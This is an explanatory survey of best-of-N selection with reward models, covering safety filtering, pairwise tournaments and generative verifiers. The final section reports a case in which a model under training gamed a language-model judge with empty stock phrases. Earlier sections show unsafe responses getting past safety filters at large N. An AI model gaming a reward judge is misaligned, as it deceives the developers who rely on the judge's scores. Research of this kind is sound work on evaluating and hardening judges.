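Discarding every candidate that looks unsafe before comparing the rest can still leave unsafe ones to choose from. When Khattar and colleagues applied this rule with misjudged object positions, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, even though all of these actions had passed the safety check.

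*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) explains how safety hacking happens with language models. A safety model first removes the responses it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model then picks the highest-scoring response from those left. The safety model misses some unsafe responses, and safety hacking occurs when one of them gets the highest score.

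Suppose that 1 per cent of responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. The probability of returning one is 63 per cent at N = 100 and 99 per cent at N = 500. More generally, if the reward scores of unsafe responses that pass have a heavier tail than those of safe responses, the probability of safety hacking approaches 100 per cent as N grows. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the average errors of both models are arbitrarily small. If only one response in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe response, 3,000 samples give a 95 per cent chance of selecting such a response. A filter's average accuracy therefore does not establish that it is safe at large N.

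Pessimistic selection limits this effect but cannot remove it. Let κ be the share of unsafe responses among those that pass the filter, and let C be the coverage of the selection rule relative to the filtered responses. The probability of returning an unsafe response then differs from κ by at most

√((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

This limit does not depend on N, but it can be loose. With κ = 1 per cent and C = 5, it allows the rule to return an unsafe response up to 21 per cent of the time. At C = 1 the rule picks at random from the filtered responses and returns an unsafe one exactly 1 per cent of the time, but it does not use the reward model. Reducing that 1 per cent requires a better safety filter. Wachi and colleagues also warn that for some reward models, pessimistic selection is no safer than taking the highest score.

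## Comparing answers in pairs instead of scoring them

All the selection rules above start from a separate score for each response. A pairwise reward model instead compares responses two at a time.

The main argument for comparing answers in pairs is that a model given two answers together may detect a difference, such as a wrong arrival time in one of them, that it would miss when reading each alone. Two other arguments are broadly true but give a pairwise model little advantage. The first is that preference data consist of comparisons, so a model that compares stays closer to its training data than one that scores. The second is that best-of-N needs only an order, so the scale of the scores is unnecessary.

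### Pairwise training and pairwise judging

A scalar reward model learns from comparisons but scores each response alone. "Pairwise" can therefore describe either the training loss or the judgement at selection time, and evidence that one works doesn't show that the other does.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study the training loss. Their theory covers data in which every response has a numerical rating, so a developer can train a scalar model f in two ways. One fits each rating r directly, and the other fits the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt:

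pointwise loss = average of (f(x, y) − r)²

pairwise loss = average of [(f(x, y) − f(x, y′)) − (r − r′)]²

Suppose two responses to an easy prompt are rated 4.5 and 4.0, and two responses to a hard prompt are rated 1.5 and 1.0. With the pointwise loss, the model must learn the three-point offset between the prompts as well as the 0.5-point gap within each. The pairwise loss uses only the gap, because the offset cancels. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of possible models, this cancellation removes an error term that arises when no model in the set can represent the offsets.

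For models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features, neither the pointwise nor the pairwise loss is always better. Taking differences removes the bias that the offsets cause, but it can also remove most of the information. For example, suppose the score is one weight times one feature, and the feature is 10 and 10.1 for the responses to one prompt, and 20 and 20.1 for the responses to another. If the ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the pointwise loss estimates the weight with a standard error of about 0.02. For the pairwise loss the standard error is 5, because the feature differs by only 0.1 within each prompt. This larger error is worth accepting only if the offsets are large enough to make the pointwise estimate misleading.

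The measured difference was less than one percentage point of rank accuracy in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's HelpSteer models. Like the models in the theory, these still scored each response separately.

### What an order requires

Scoring each response separately always produces a consistent ranking. Swapping the order of two responses cannot change which one wins, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A pairwise model computes its verdict from both texts at once, so the verdict can change when the responses are swapped, and the model can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

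Position bias can make a judge's preference depend on the order of the responses. Suppose a judge adds a bonus of 1 to the Bradley–Terry score of whichever response comes first. If the better response leads by 0.5 before the bonus, it wins 82 per cent of the time when it comes first and 38 per cent when it comes second. An unbiased judge would pick it 62 per cent of the time in either position.

Randomising the order of the two responses is the remedy that takes the least computation. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) use it in *OpenDeepThink*, a system that solves hard problems by comparing and revising many attempts. In the example, the better response would then win 60 per cent of the time on average. The bias no longer systematically favours one response, but the verdict on a given pair still depends on which response came first.

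A more thorough remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) averages the grades that a judge gives each answer in the two positions. This cancels the position bonus exactly if the bonus is constant, but it doubles the number of judge calls. Some developers avoid the problem by going back to separate scores, as *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does for generated videos.

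Cyclic preferences break the other rule. In the train example, a judge might prefer A to B because A explains every step, B to C because C gives the wrong time, and C to A because C's neat layout stands out next to A's working. Each verdict depends on a different feature, and no set of scores can reproduce all three. A scalar model would avoid the cycle, but it might rank C first even though C gives the wrong time.

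Random mistakes also create cycles. If three responses have a true order and the judge gets each pair right with probability p, independently of the others, the three verdicts form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). This is 12 per cent when p is 0.86.

Some uses of a reward model require more than a consistent order. Filtering training data across prompts, for example, requires scores that are comparable between prompts, which a judge that only picks winners does not provide. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *WorldReasonBench*, a test of video generators, where comparing two videos gives a stronger signal about their order but no continuous score for either.

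### Four kinds of tournament

A developer can turn pairwise verdicts into one winner in several ways:

- **Sequential champion.** The judge compares the first two responses, and the winner then meets each remaining response in turn.
- **Knockout.** The responses meet in random pairs, the losers drop out, and the winners meet in the next round.
- **Round robin.** Every response meets every other, and the one with the most wins is selected.
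- **Sparse comparisons.** Each response meets a few random opponents, and a statistical model estimates a score for each response from the results.

The table gives the cost of each for N = 16.

| Procedure | Comparisons | With both orders | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential champion | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Knockout | 15 | 30 | 4 |
| Round robin | 120 | 240 | 1 |
| Sparse, four opponents each | 32 | 64 | 1 |

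A scalar reward model scores 16 responses in 16 calls, each of which reads one response. A comparison reads two, so even a knockout tournament processes nearly twice as much response text. All comparisons within a round can run at the same time, so how long a user waits depends on the number of rounds.

In a knockout, one early mistake can eliminate the best response. Suppose D, the bare answer, loses to all three responses in the cycle above. If A meets C first, C eliminates A and then loses to B. If A meets B first, C wins. If A meets D first, A wins. The verdicts on all six pairs are the same in each case, so whether the user gets the best response or the wrong one depends only on the draw. In a round robin, A, B and C would tie with two wins each.

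Such mistakes are more likely to eliminate the best response when it must win more matches in a row. Suppose the best of 16 responses beats any opponent 86 per cent of the time, and errors are independent. It then wins a knockout with probability 0.86⁴, or 55 per cent. If each response instead enters in turn to face the current champion, the best one wins 35 per cent of the time on average, because it must win up to 15 comparisons in a row if it enters early. In a round robin, it wins about 90 per cent of the time if its 15 opponents are all equally good, because a mistake takes away one win but does not eliminate it.

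In Sandan and colleagues' version of the knockout, the judge grades both answers in every match, and an answer's final grade is the average over all its matches. However, an answer that loses in the first round has a grade from only one match, while the finalists have several.

Sparse comparisons save money compared with a round robin, but responses face opponents of different strength. Two responses may each win three of their four matches, one against strong opponents and the other against weak ones. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by giving each response i a score s_i and choosing the scores that maximise

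Σ log σ(s_winner − s_loser) − (λ/2) · Σ s_i²

The first sum runs over all comparisons, and a tie counts as half a win for each response. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, fitted to the verdicts on one pool. Without the second term, the score of an unbeaten response could grow without limit.

A few opponents are enough to separate good responses from bad ones, but not to rank the good ones. Zhou and colleagues gave each of 20 programs four opponents in the early rounds and ten in the last. In simulations on ten hard problems, a fixed budget was best spent by giving each of N programs about N/2 opponents. This takes N²/4 comparisons in total, or 64 for 16 programs. If the pattern held for 1,000 programs, it would take 250,000 comparisons, whereas a scalar reward model would need 1,000 scores.

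### Scores that look good but select badly

Landesberg (2026) tested how much information separate scores lose in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The judges are general language models instructed to grade a response, not reward models with a trained scalar head, and this difference matters for the results on ties.

The main benchmark has 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Each prompt has four ordinary responses from Llama models with 70 or 405 billion parameters, and a fifth that is deliberately bad. Each response has a stored quality score that serves as the reference, although Landesberg notes that this score is only a proxy for true quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the responses from 0 to 100, and the system selected the ordinary response with the highest grade, breaking ties at random.

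Landesberg measures the result by recovery, the share of the possible gain that selection achieves:

recovery = (selected − random) / (best − random)

Each term is an average reference score. A recovery of 0 per cent means selection is no better than a random pick, and 100 per cent means it always finds the best response.

Across all prompts and responses, GPT-5's grades correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But recovery was only 21.0 per cent (95 per cent interval 18.9 to 23.3). GPT-5 picked the best response for 31.6 per cent of prompts, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four responses.

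The global correlation is misleading because it includes differences between prompts. In an invented case with two prompts, the responses to the hard prompt have true qualities of 0.2 and 0.3, and the judge scores them 0.3 and 0.2. The responses to the easy prompt have true qualities of 0.8 and 0.9, and the judge scores them 0.9 and 0.8. The correlation across the four responses is 0.95, but the judge picks the worse response for both prompts.

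Landesberg removed the differences between prompts by subtracting each prompt's average from the grades and from the reference scores. The correlation between the remaining values, which is what matters for selection, was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the reference scores and 74 per cent in the grades. Similarly, the Bradley–Terry loss leaves an additive constant undetermined for each prompt, and these constants can change a scalar model's global correlation without changing any selection.

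Four other judges showed the same gap on a sample of 500 prompts, as did GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model.

| Judge | Global correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Rescaling the grades does not help. Landesberg fitted a curve that kept the order of each judge's grades but brought them closer to the reference. The global correlation rose by about 23 per cent on average, but recovery fell slightly, by 0.3 points.

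Easy comparisons also make a judge look better than it is. When the test included the deliberately bad responses, GPT-5's global correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21 to 67 per cent, although its ability to choose among the ordinary responses did not change. Best-of-N normally selects among responses from a single language model, which may be harder to tell apart. In a pilot with four samples from Llama 3.3 70B for each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's grades had a global correlation of 0.70 with GPT-5.2's, but recovery was 2.2 per cent, an imprecise estimate given so few prompts.

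### How much comes from ties

GPT-5 had trouble partly because it used only about 20 different grades. It gave equal grades to two responses to the same prompt in about 67 per cent of pairs, whereas the reference scores tied in only 16 per cent. When GPT-5's grades tied, the system could only pick at random.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, allowing ties, and checked its verdicts against the grades it gave each answer separately.

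| Method | Ties | Agreement with the reference when not tied | Agreement with ties as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate grades | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Direct comparison does better than random guessing when separate grades tie. In 3,662 pairs, the separate grades tied although the reference favoured one answer. Direct comparison reached a decision on 97.9 per cent of these pairs and was right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from breaking the ties at random. The judge could therefore detect many differences that its grades did not reflect.

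These recovery figures are not directly comparable with the 21.0 per cent from the main benchmark. They describe a choice between two responses and equal twice the agreement minus one, so choosing a slightly worse response counts as much as choosing a much worse one. The pairs also include 500 in which one response is deliberately bad. If both methods judged all of these correctly, excluding them would lower recovery to about 15 per cent for separate grades and 58 per cent for direct comparison.

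The accuracy of direct comparison rose from 66.3 per cent for pairs with the smallest gaps in reference score to 94.1 per cent for pairs with the largest. In a knockout, the best response tends to meet its closest rivals in the later rounds, where the judge is least reliable, but losing to a close rival lowers the quality of the selected response only slightly.

Ties can also be reduced while still scoring each response separately. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge grade each response five times and averaged the results. The share of prompts with a tie for the highest grade fell from 99 to 29 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent, so coarse grades cannot have been the whole problem.

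Tang and colleagues instead average the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge gives a video a 60 per cent chance of a 4 and a 40 per cent chance of a 5, they record 4.4. A video with chances of 70 and 30 per cent gets 4.3, although the most likely grade for both is 4. They found that when the judge wrote out a single grade, two thirds of pairs still tied even with written criteria. Using the probabilities spread the scores out much more.

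A trained scalar reward model outputs a continuous score and rarely produces exact ties, so it has less to gain from forced decisions than the judges in Landesberg's study. It can still rank nearly tied responses in the wrong order. Direct comparison might correct some of those errors, but the rise from 21 to 61 per cent does not measure that benefit.

### From better pairs to better selections

More accurate verdicts on pairs do not always lead to a better choice from a pool of responses. Landesberg also compared grading four responses separately with judging all six pairs. A further simulation used only four of the six pairs, to match the number of judgments in separate grading.

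| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate grades | Recovery, round robin | Recovery, four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The round robin selected worse responses with both judges, and it used 2.4 times as many tokens with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.1 times as many with GPT-5. Running all six comparisons was slightly worse than running four. The samples are small and the results have no confidence intervals, so the differences may partly be chance. GPT-5's recovery with separate grades was far above the 21 per cent it reached on the main benchmark, which suggests the size of the effect depends strongly on the test.

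Another of Landesberg's analyses gave the opposite result. On 3,741 prompts with four responses each, choosing the response with the best record in the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7 to 51.3 per cent. But only about one prompt in 5,000 had comparisons for every pair of responses, and Landesberg calls the analysis exploratory. Neither result settles whether pairwise judging improves best-of-4, and both concern prompted judges.

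Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in their programming experiments. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written the programs. On 500 pairs, it identified the better program 86 per cent of the time when it compared the two directly and 59 per cent when it judged each separately. It tended to accept wrong programs when judging them one at a time.

On 64 hard problems, a random program from the pool of 20 was correct 11 per cent of the time. The top-ranked program was correct 23 per cent of the time with 40 pairwise comparisons per problem, and 26 per cent of the time when each program was instead judged separately 14 times, for 280 judgements per problem. The difference is about two problems out of 64, so the two methods selected about equally well. The clearer advantage of pairwise comparison here is that it needed a seventh as many calls.

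The full system also rewrites the programs between rounds, using criticism from the comparisons. After three rounds of rewriting and a final 100 comparisons, the selected program was correct 50 per cent of the time. A system that refined its programs but judged each one on its own reached 41 per cent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the whole 9-point difference to selection, but 36 per cent of the programs in their final pool were correct, compared with 33 per cent in the other system's pool. Selection added 14 points over a random pick in their system and 8 in the other, so better selection accounts for about 6 of the 9 points.

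The same system did less well when correct answers were harder to recognise. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the accuracy of the top-ranked answer fell from 58.5 to 54.3 per cent over two rounds of comparison and rewriting. It rose by 5 points in mathematics but fell by 25 points in the humanities and social sciences, which had only eight questions. The accuracy of a majority vote over the same answers rose by 3.1 points over those rounds, so the lower accuracy of the top-ranked answer seems to come from the ranking rather than from worse answers.

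Sandan and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on the task. They compared grades from three Llama models with expert grades of university exam answers and machine translations. The average correlation was 0.405 when the models graded each answer separately, 0.441 when they compared answers in a knockout with each pair shown in one order, and 0.475 when they saw each pair in both orders. About half of the improvement came from correcting for the effect of position. But for the 70-billion-parameter judge, the knockout with both orders lowered the correlation on translations from 0.397 to 0.268. These correlations measure agreement over all answers, not the quality of the winner.

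Comparison may contribute to such failures by drawing attention to the wrong differences. Landesberg cites *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that comparing responses can amplify a judge's biases, depending on the task and the prompt. For example, a judge with a mild preference for neat layout could give layout more weight when it sees a neat response next to a plain one.

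Scoring each answer separately can also beat a tournament if the grader has good supporting material. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofGrader, which has a language model grade a proof from 0 to 7 several times and combines the grades. The researchers measured each design's errors against expert grades for 435 proofs of 145 competition problems. With OpenAI's o3 as the grader, the average error of a single grade was 1.68 points without any supporting material and 0.96 with a reference solution and a marking scheme.

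When ProofGrader selected the best of 16 proofs, its choices averaged a grade of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for a simple right-or-wrong grader and 4.62 for selection by human grades. ProofGrader also outperformed a knockout tournament, which required more computation.

The marking scheme limits what this result implies for everyday best-of-N. A developer can prepare one for a known competition problem, but a system that answers new questions usually has no reference solution. The result shows that the information available to a judge can matter more than whether it reads one response or two. It does not show that scoring responses separately would work better than comparing them if both methods had the same limited information.

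### When a tournament is guaranteed to work

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, prove that a round robin can select a good response with probability as close to 1 as desired. In their setting, every response is either good or bad. The comparison model learns from pools of labeled responses and only has to be right about pairs of one good and one bad response.

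The proof relies on counting wins. Suppose a pool of 15 contains 3 good responses and 12 bad ones, and the model correctly judges every pair that has one of each. Each good response beats all 12 bad ones, so it has at least 12 wins. Each bad response loses to all 3 good ones, so it can beat at most the other 11 bad ones. The response with the most wins must therefore be good, even if the model's preferences form cycles among the good responses or among the bad ones.

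For this to work, the pool must contain a good response and the comparisons must be very accurate. Let γ be the smallest probability, over all prompts, that the language model writes a good response, and let ε be the acceptable chance of failure. The guarantee requires a pool of

N ≥ (1/γ) · ln(2/ε)

and a comparison model that wrongly judges a random pair with probability at most ε / (N(N − 1)).

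If a fifth of responses are good and the acceptable chance of failure is 10 per cent, N must be at least 15. For the guarantee to hold, the model must then misjudge at most one random pair in 2,100. About a third of random pairs are mixed, with one good response and one bad, so the model's accuracy on mixed pairs must be about 99.85 per cent, far above the 86 per cent that Zhou and colleagues measured. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a round robin often selects well despite a few errors. But the theorem gives no guarantee for judges as inaccurate as those in the experiments.

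Whether a model can learn to compare this accurately depends on what Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension. This is the largest number of response pairs for which the set of possible reward functions allows every combination of winners, so knowing the winners of some pairs doesn't help predict the others. They prove that if the set contains the true reward function, a model can learn from a finite amount of data exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. Their guarantee requires an amount of data that grows roughly with the square of N.

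If the judge decides every mixed pair correctly, a knockout also returns a good response, because a good response can lose only to another good one. For a pool of 15, a knockout needs 14 comparisons and a round robin needs 105. The round robin's extra comparisons are useful when the judge makes mistakes, a case the counting argument does not cover.

Hanneke and colleagues also give an example where comparing responses works but learning to label each one good or bad fails. The possible responses to each prompt have a known order of quality, but the cut-off between good and bad changes unpredictably from prompt to prompt. The language model generates only the worst good response and the best bad one. No amount of training reveals the cut-off for a new prompt, so labelling each response separately is guesswork. A model that compares the two responses can pick the better one using the order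 alone.

A scalar reward model could solve this example too, by giving higher scores to responses earlier in the order. The failure therefore applies to separate yes-or-no labels, not to separate scores in general. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning real-valued scores and then choosing the highest-scoring response can match the tournament's guarantee.

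## Reward models that write out their judgement

A generative reward model gives its judgement as text, but best-of-N needs a ranking, so the developer must turn the text into scores or results of matches between responses.

### From a verdict to a ranking

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained such models for best-of-N on problems with checkable answers. The simplest version reads a problem and a candidate solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the model gives to the word "Yes":

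r(x, y) = P(Yes | x, y)

Two solutions that would both get a "Yes" can still have different scores, such as 0.97 and 0.81, so exact ties are rare.

This version is very close to a scalar reward model. A language model computes the probability of each word from a weighted sum of its internal numbers φ, with a separate list of weights η for every word. The logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No" is therefore

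(η_Yes − η_No) · φ(x, y)

which has the same form as the scalar score η · φ(x, y). It is no surprise, then, that this version did only about as well as a scalar verifier in the tests, or slightly better.

Written reasoning makes a bigger difference. The model first checks the solution step by step and then answers the same question, so the probability of "Yes" depends on what it has written. In one test problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of her time spent editing. The candidate solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12 per cent, but the correct answer is 20 per cent. The scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.84 out of 1. The generative verifier wrote that the editing time should be in hours and gave it 0.25.

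To learn this, the model needs examples of written checks. Zhang and colleagues generated them with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and kept those that ended in the right verdict. That filter is weak on its own, because a guess is right half the time. They therefore also gave Gemini a reference solution while it wrote the checks. This made the trained verifier clearly better, even though the verifier never sees a reference solution.

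A language model picks its words partly at random, so two checks of the same solution can reach different verdicts. The developer can sample K checks and average the results:

score = (1/K) · Σ P(Yes | x, y, check k)

Zhang and colleagues used K = 32. Other systems add up numerical grades or decide each comparison between two responses by a majority vote of sampled verdicts.

### What averaging can correct

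Suppose a judge checks each response in the train example in writing and ends with yes or no. It approves response A, which is correct, in 70 per cent of samples. It approves C, which is wrong but polite and neat, in 40 per cent. It approves E, which is wrong but repeatedly claims to have passed a check, in 90 per cent. These figures are invented. The response with more approvals wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

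| Checks per response | A beats C | A beats E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 40% |
| 5 | 83% | 22% |
| 32 | over 99% | 2% |

With enough checks, the judge almost always prefers A to C. Against E, the extra checks make the wrong choice nearly certain. Each sampled judgement can be written as

judgement k = true quality + shared error + random error k

Averaging K independent judgements divides the variance of the random error by K but leaves the shared error unchanged. Ensembles of scalar models have the same limit. Samples from a single model probably share more of their errors than the members of an ensemble do, because they all come from the same weights.

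Sampling also makes the judge's results vary between runs, whereas a scalar model normally gives the same text the same score. With one check per response, two runs of this judge on A and C would pick different winners 46 per cent of the time. With 32 checks, that falls to about 1 per cent, so much of the benefit of repeated sampling comes from removing noise that written judgement added.

### Results against scalar models

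Zhang and colleagues trained 9-billion-parameter verifiers on school-level word problems and used them to select among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro. On new problems of the same kind, selection with written checks raised accuracy from 73 to 93.4 per cent. They then applied the same verifiers to mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

| Subject | One solution | Best-of-N, scalar verifier | Best-of-N, written checks |
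|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The written checks add between 0.5 and 3.5 points to the scalar verifier's results, with larger gains on the harder subjects. The two hardest subjects have only 100 questions each, so the gains there amount to three or four questions.

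On competition problems from MATH, the generative verifier matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions, five instead of 32. But it wrote 32 checks for each solution, or 160 in total. If a check is about as long as a solution, the generative method writes about five times as much text as the scalar method.

DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, extends written judgement to general requests, where no answer key exists (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*). The model reads all the responses to a prompt together. It writes principles that suit the prompt, then a critique of the responses, and finally a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each response. During training it received a reward of +1 when it gave the best response the highest score and −1 when it did not.

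The developer can use more computation by sampling several judgements, shuffling the responses before each one to counter position bias, and adding up the scores. With 32 samples, the totals range from 32 to 320, so ties are much rarer than on a ten-point scale. A separate scalar reward model can also estimate which judgements are sound, so that only the scores from the better half are added.

The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with a scalar model that the team trained from the same base model on all the compatible data. The figures measure how accurately each model picks the best response from prepared sets, so they don't show how either model would behave as N grows.

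| Benchmark | Scalar model | One judgement | Sum of 32 | Sum of the better half of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7% | 86.0% | 88.5% | 90.4% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3% | 64.7% | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 66.7% | 59.8% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| Average | 68.6% | 69.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |

DeepSeek-GRM has the higher average, but the scalar model scores higher on both parts of PPE, even when DeepSeek-GRM uses 32 judgements. The scalar model's lead includes checkable answers, where one might expect written reasoning to help most. The overall ranking of the two kinds of model depends on which benchmarks are included in the average.

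The benefit of extra judgements also shrinks quickly. Going from one sampled judgement to eight raised the average by 2.7 points, and going from eight to 32 raised it by another 0.4. This pattern is consistent with the first few samples removing most of the random error. *RRC* (2026) reports that using more computation for judging also helps when developers train language models against generative reward models.

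*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports the largest advantage over a scalar model in best-of-N. Its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models compare two responses at a time, write a long chain of reasoning and must name a winner. Training used about 420,000 preference pairs and rewarded only the verdict, without giving the models examples of good reasoning to copy. A knockout tournament of these comparisons picks one response from the pool.

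The researchers ran this on the pools of 32 answers from PPE, the benchmark Gui and colleagues used to look for drops in accuracy.

| Selection by | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 27B (scalar) | 67.0% | 56.3% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o (prompted judge) | 64.8% | 56.9% | 46.3% |
| Reward Reasoning Model 7B | 69.1% | 82.0% | 49.2% |
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B | 81.3% | 89.8% | 61.1% |
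| Reward Reasoning Model 32B, five votes per match | 83.0% | 91.8% | 64.3% |

On MATH, even the 7-billion-parameter model beats the much larger scalar model by 26 points. But these judges started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained for step-by-step reasoning, and such a judge can often solve the problem itself and look for the response that matches its answer. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter starting model, working on its own, got 56.9 per cent of GPQA questions right in a single attempt, though possibly on a different selection of questions. A developer who has such a judge could therefore get close to 61.1 per cent by asking it the questions directly, without generating 32 answers to each with weaker models and running 31 comparisons.

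To isolate the effect of the reasoning, the researchers also trained judges from the same starting models on the same data, but with verdicts only. Writing out the reasoning helps most when the judgement depends on steps that the judge can work through. At 32 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench's code and maths pairs from 90.9 to 98.3 per cent, but lowered it on Chat Hard, where the responses differ subtly, from 85.1 to 81.1 per cent. At 7 billion, it raised accuracy on code and maths from 79.5 to 90.0 per cent, but lowered it on safety from 85.5 to 80.7. The Skywork scalar model still had the highest RewardBench average, at 94.3 per cent against 91.9 for the 32-billion-parameter model with 16 votes.

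### The price of a written check

A written check can be as long as the response it judges, so it takes far more computation than a scalar score. Montgomery and colleagues compared the two on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. Generating 32 solutions to one problem took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Scoring them with a 1.5-billion-parameter scalar verifier added 2 per cent. Checking each once with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier, added about 155 per cent.

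With the scalar verifier alone, best-of-32 answered 60.8 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 66.6 per cent for taking the most common answer. Montgomery and colleagues therefore combined the verifier's scores with how often each answer appeared. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions give the answer 12 with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and one gives 15 with a score of 0.9, best-of-4 returns 15 but weighted voting returns 12. Weighted voting reached 68.8 per cent, and a related rule that penalises answers with little support reached 69.1 per cent.

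They then gave both approaches the same total amount of computation for generating and checking solutions, and combined Heimdall's scores with voting as well. The scalar combination was 6.1 points more accurate at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations and 2.5 points more accurate at 10¹⁶. Above about 2.2 × 10¹⁶, enough to generate some 35 solutions without any checking, Heimdall with two checks per solution was more accurate. When computation is limited, generating extra solutions helps more than careful checking, since no verifier can pick a correct answer that is not in the pool. Careful checking helps more once further solutions add little.

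The comparison uses a small scalar verifier and a generative one about 20 times its size, so it is weak evidence about which design is better at equal size. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems. Voting requires answers that match exactly, so it can't be used for essays or advice.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compares models of similar size, though they use different amounts of computation. Each of the 1,097 test items has four responses in different styles. The prompt states or implies which style the user needs, such as a precise legal definition or an informal explanation for teenagers, so only one response fits. Random selection would pick it 25 per cent of the time.

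| Reward model | Pairs in the right order | Best-of-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (scalar) | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B (scalar) | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, probability of a verdict word | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, responses judged as a list | 58.2% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, separate grades | 43.8% | 20.0% |

The last three rows all use Qwen2.5, a general-purpose language model, so the differences between them come from how its judgement is turned into a ranking. Grading each response separately does worse than chance because the test counts ties as mistakes and coarse grades often tie. Reading the probability of a verdict word more than doubles the best-of-4 accuracy without any training. The best scalar model is still more accurate, but unlike Qwen2.5, it was trained as a reward model.

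Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice and checked whether the ranking of the four responses stayed the same. Scalar models tended to be both accurate and consistent, while generative models showed more of a trade-off between the two. Writing out a judgement therefore does not fix the instability that scalar models show when prompts are reworded, and it adds the judge's instructions as another text whose wording can change the result.

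### Approval for responses with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of a generative judge, discovered by accident during a training run. The language model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only short stock phrases that normally introduce a solution, but the judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, kept approving them.

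Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten responses with no real content, such as a single punctuation mark or an opening phrase with nothing after it. The questions came from five sets, three of them mathematical. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the response, and had to decide whether the response was correct, so every approval was an error.

| Judge | Average error rate | Highest error rate |
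|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on graded and empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The highest rate is for the worst combination of response and question set. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low error rates and judged ordinary answers well, but the error rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion, so larger judges were not safer.

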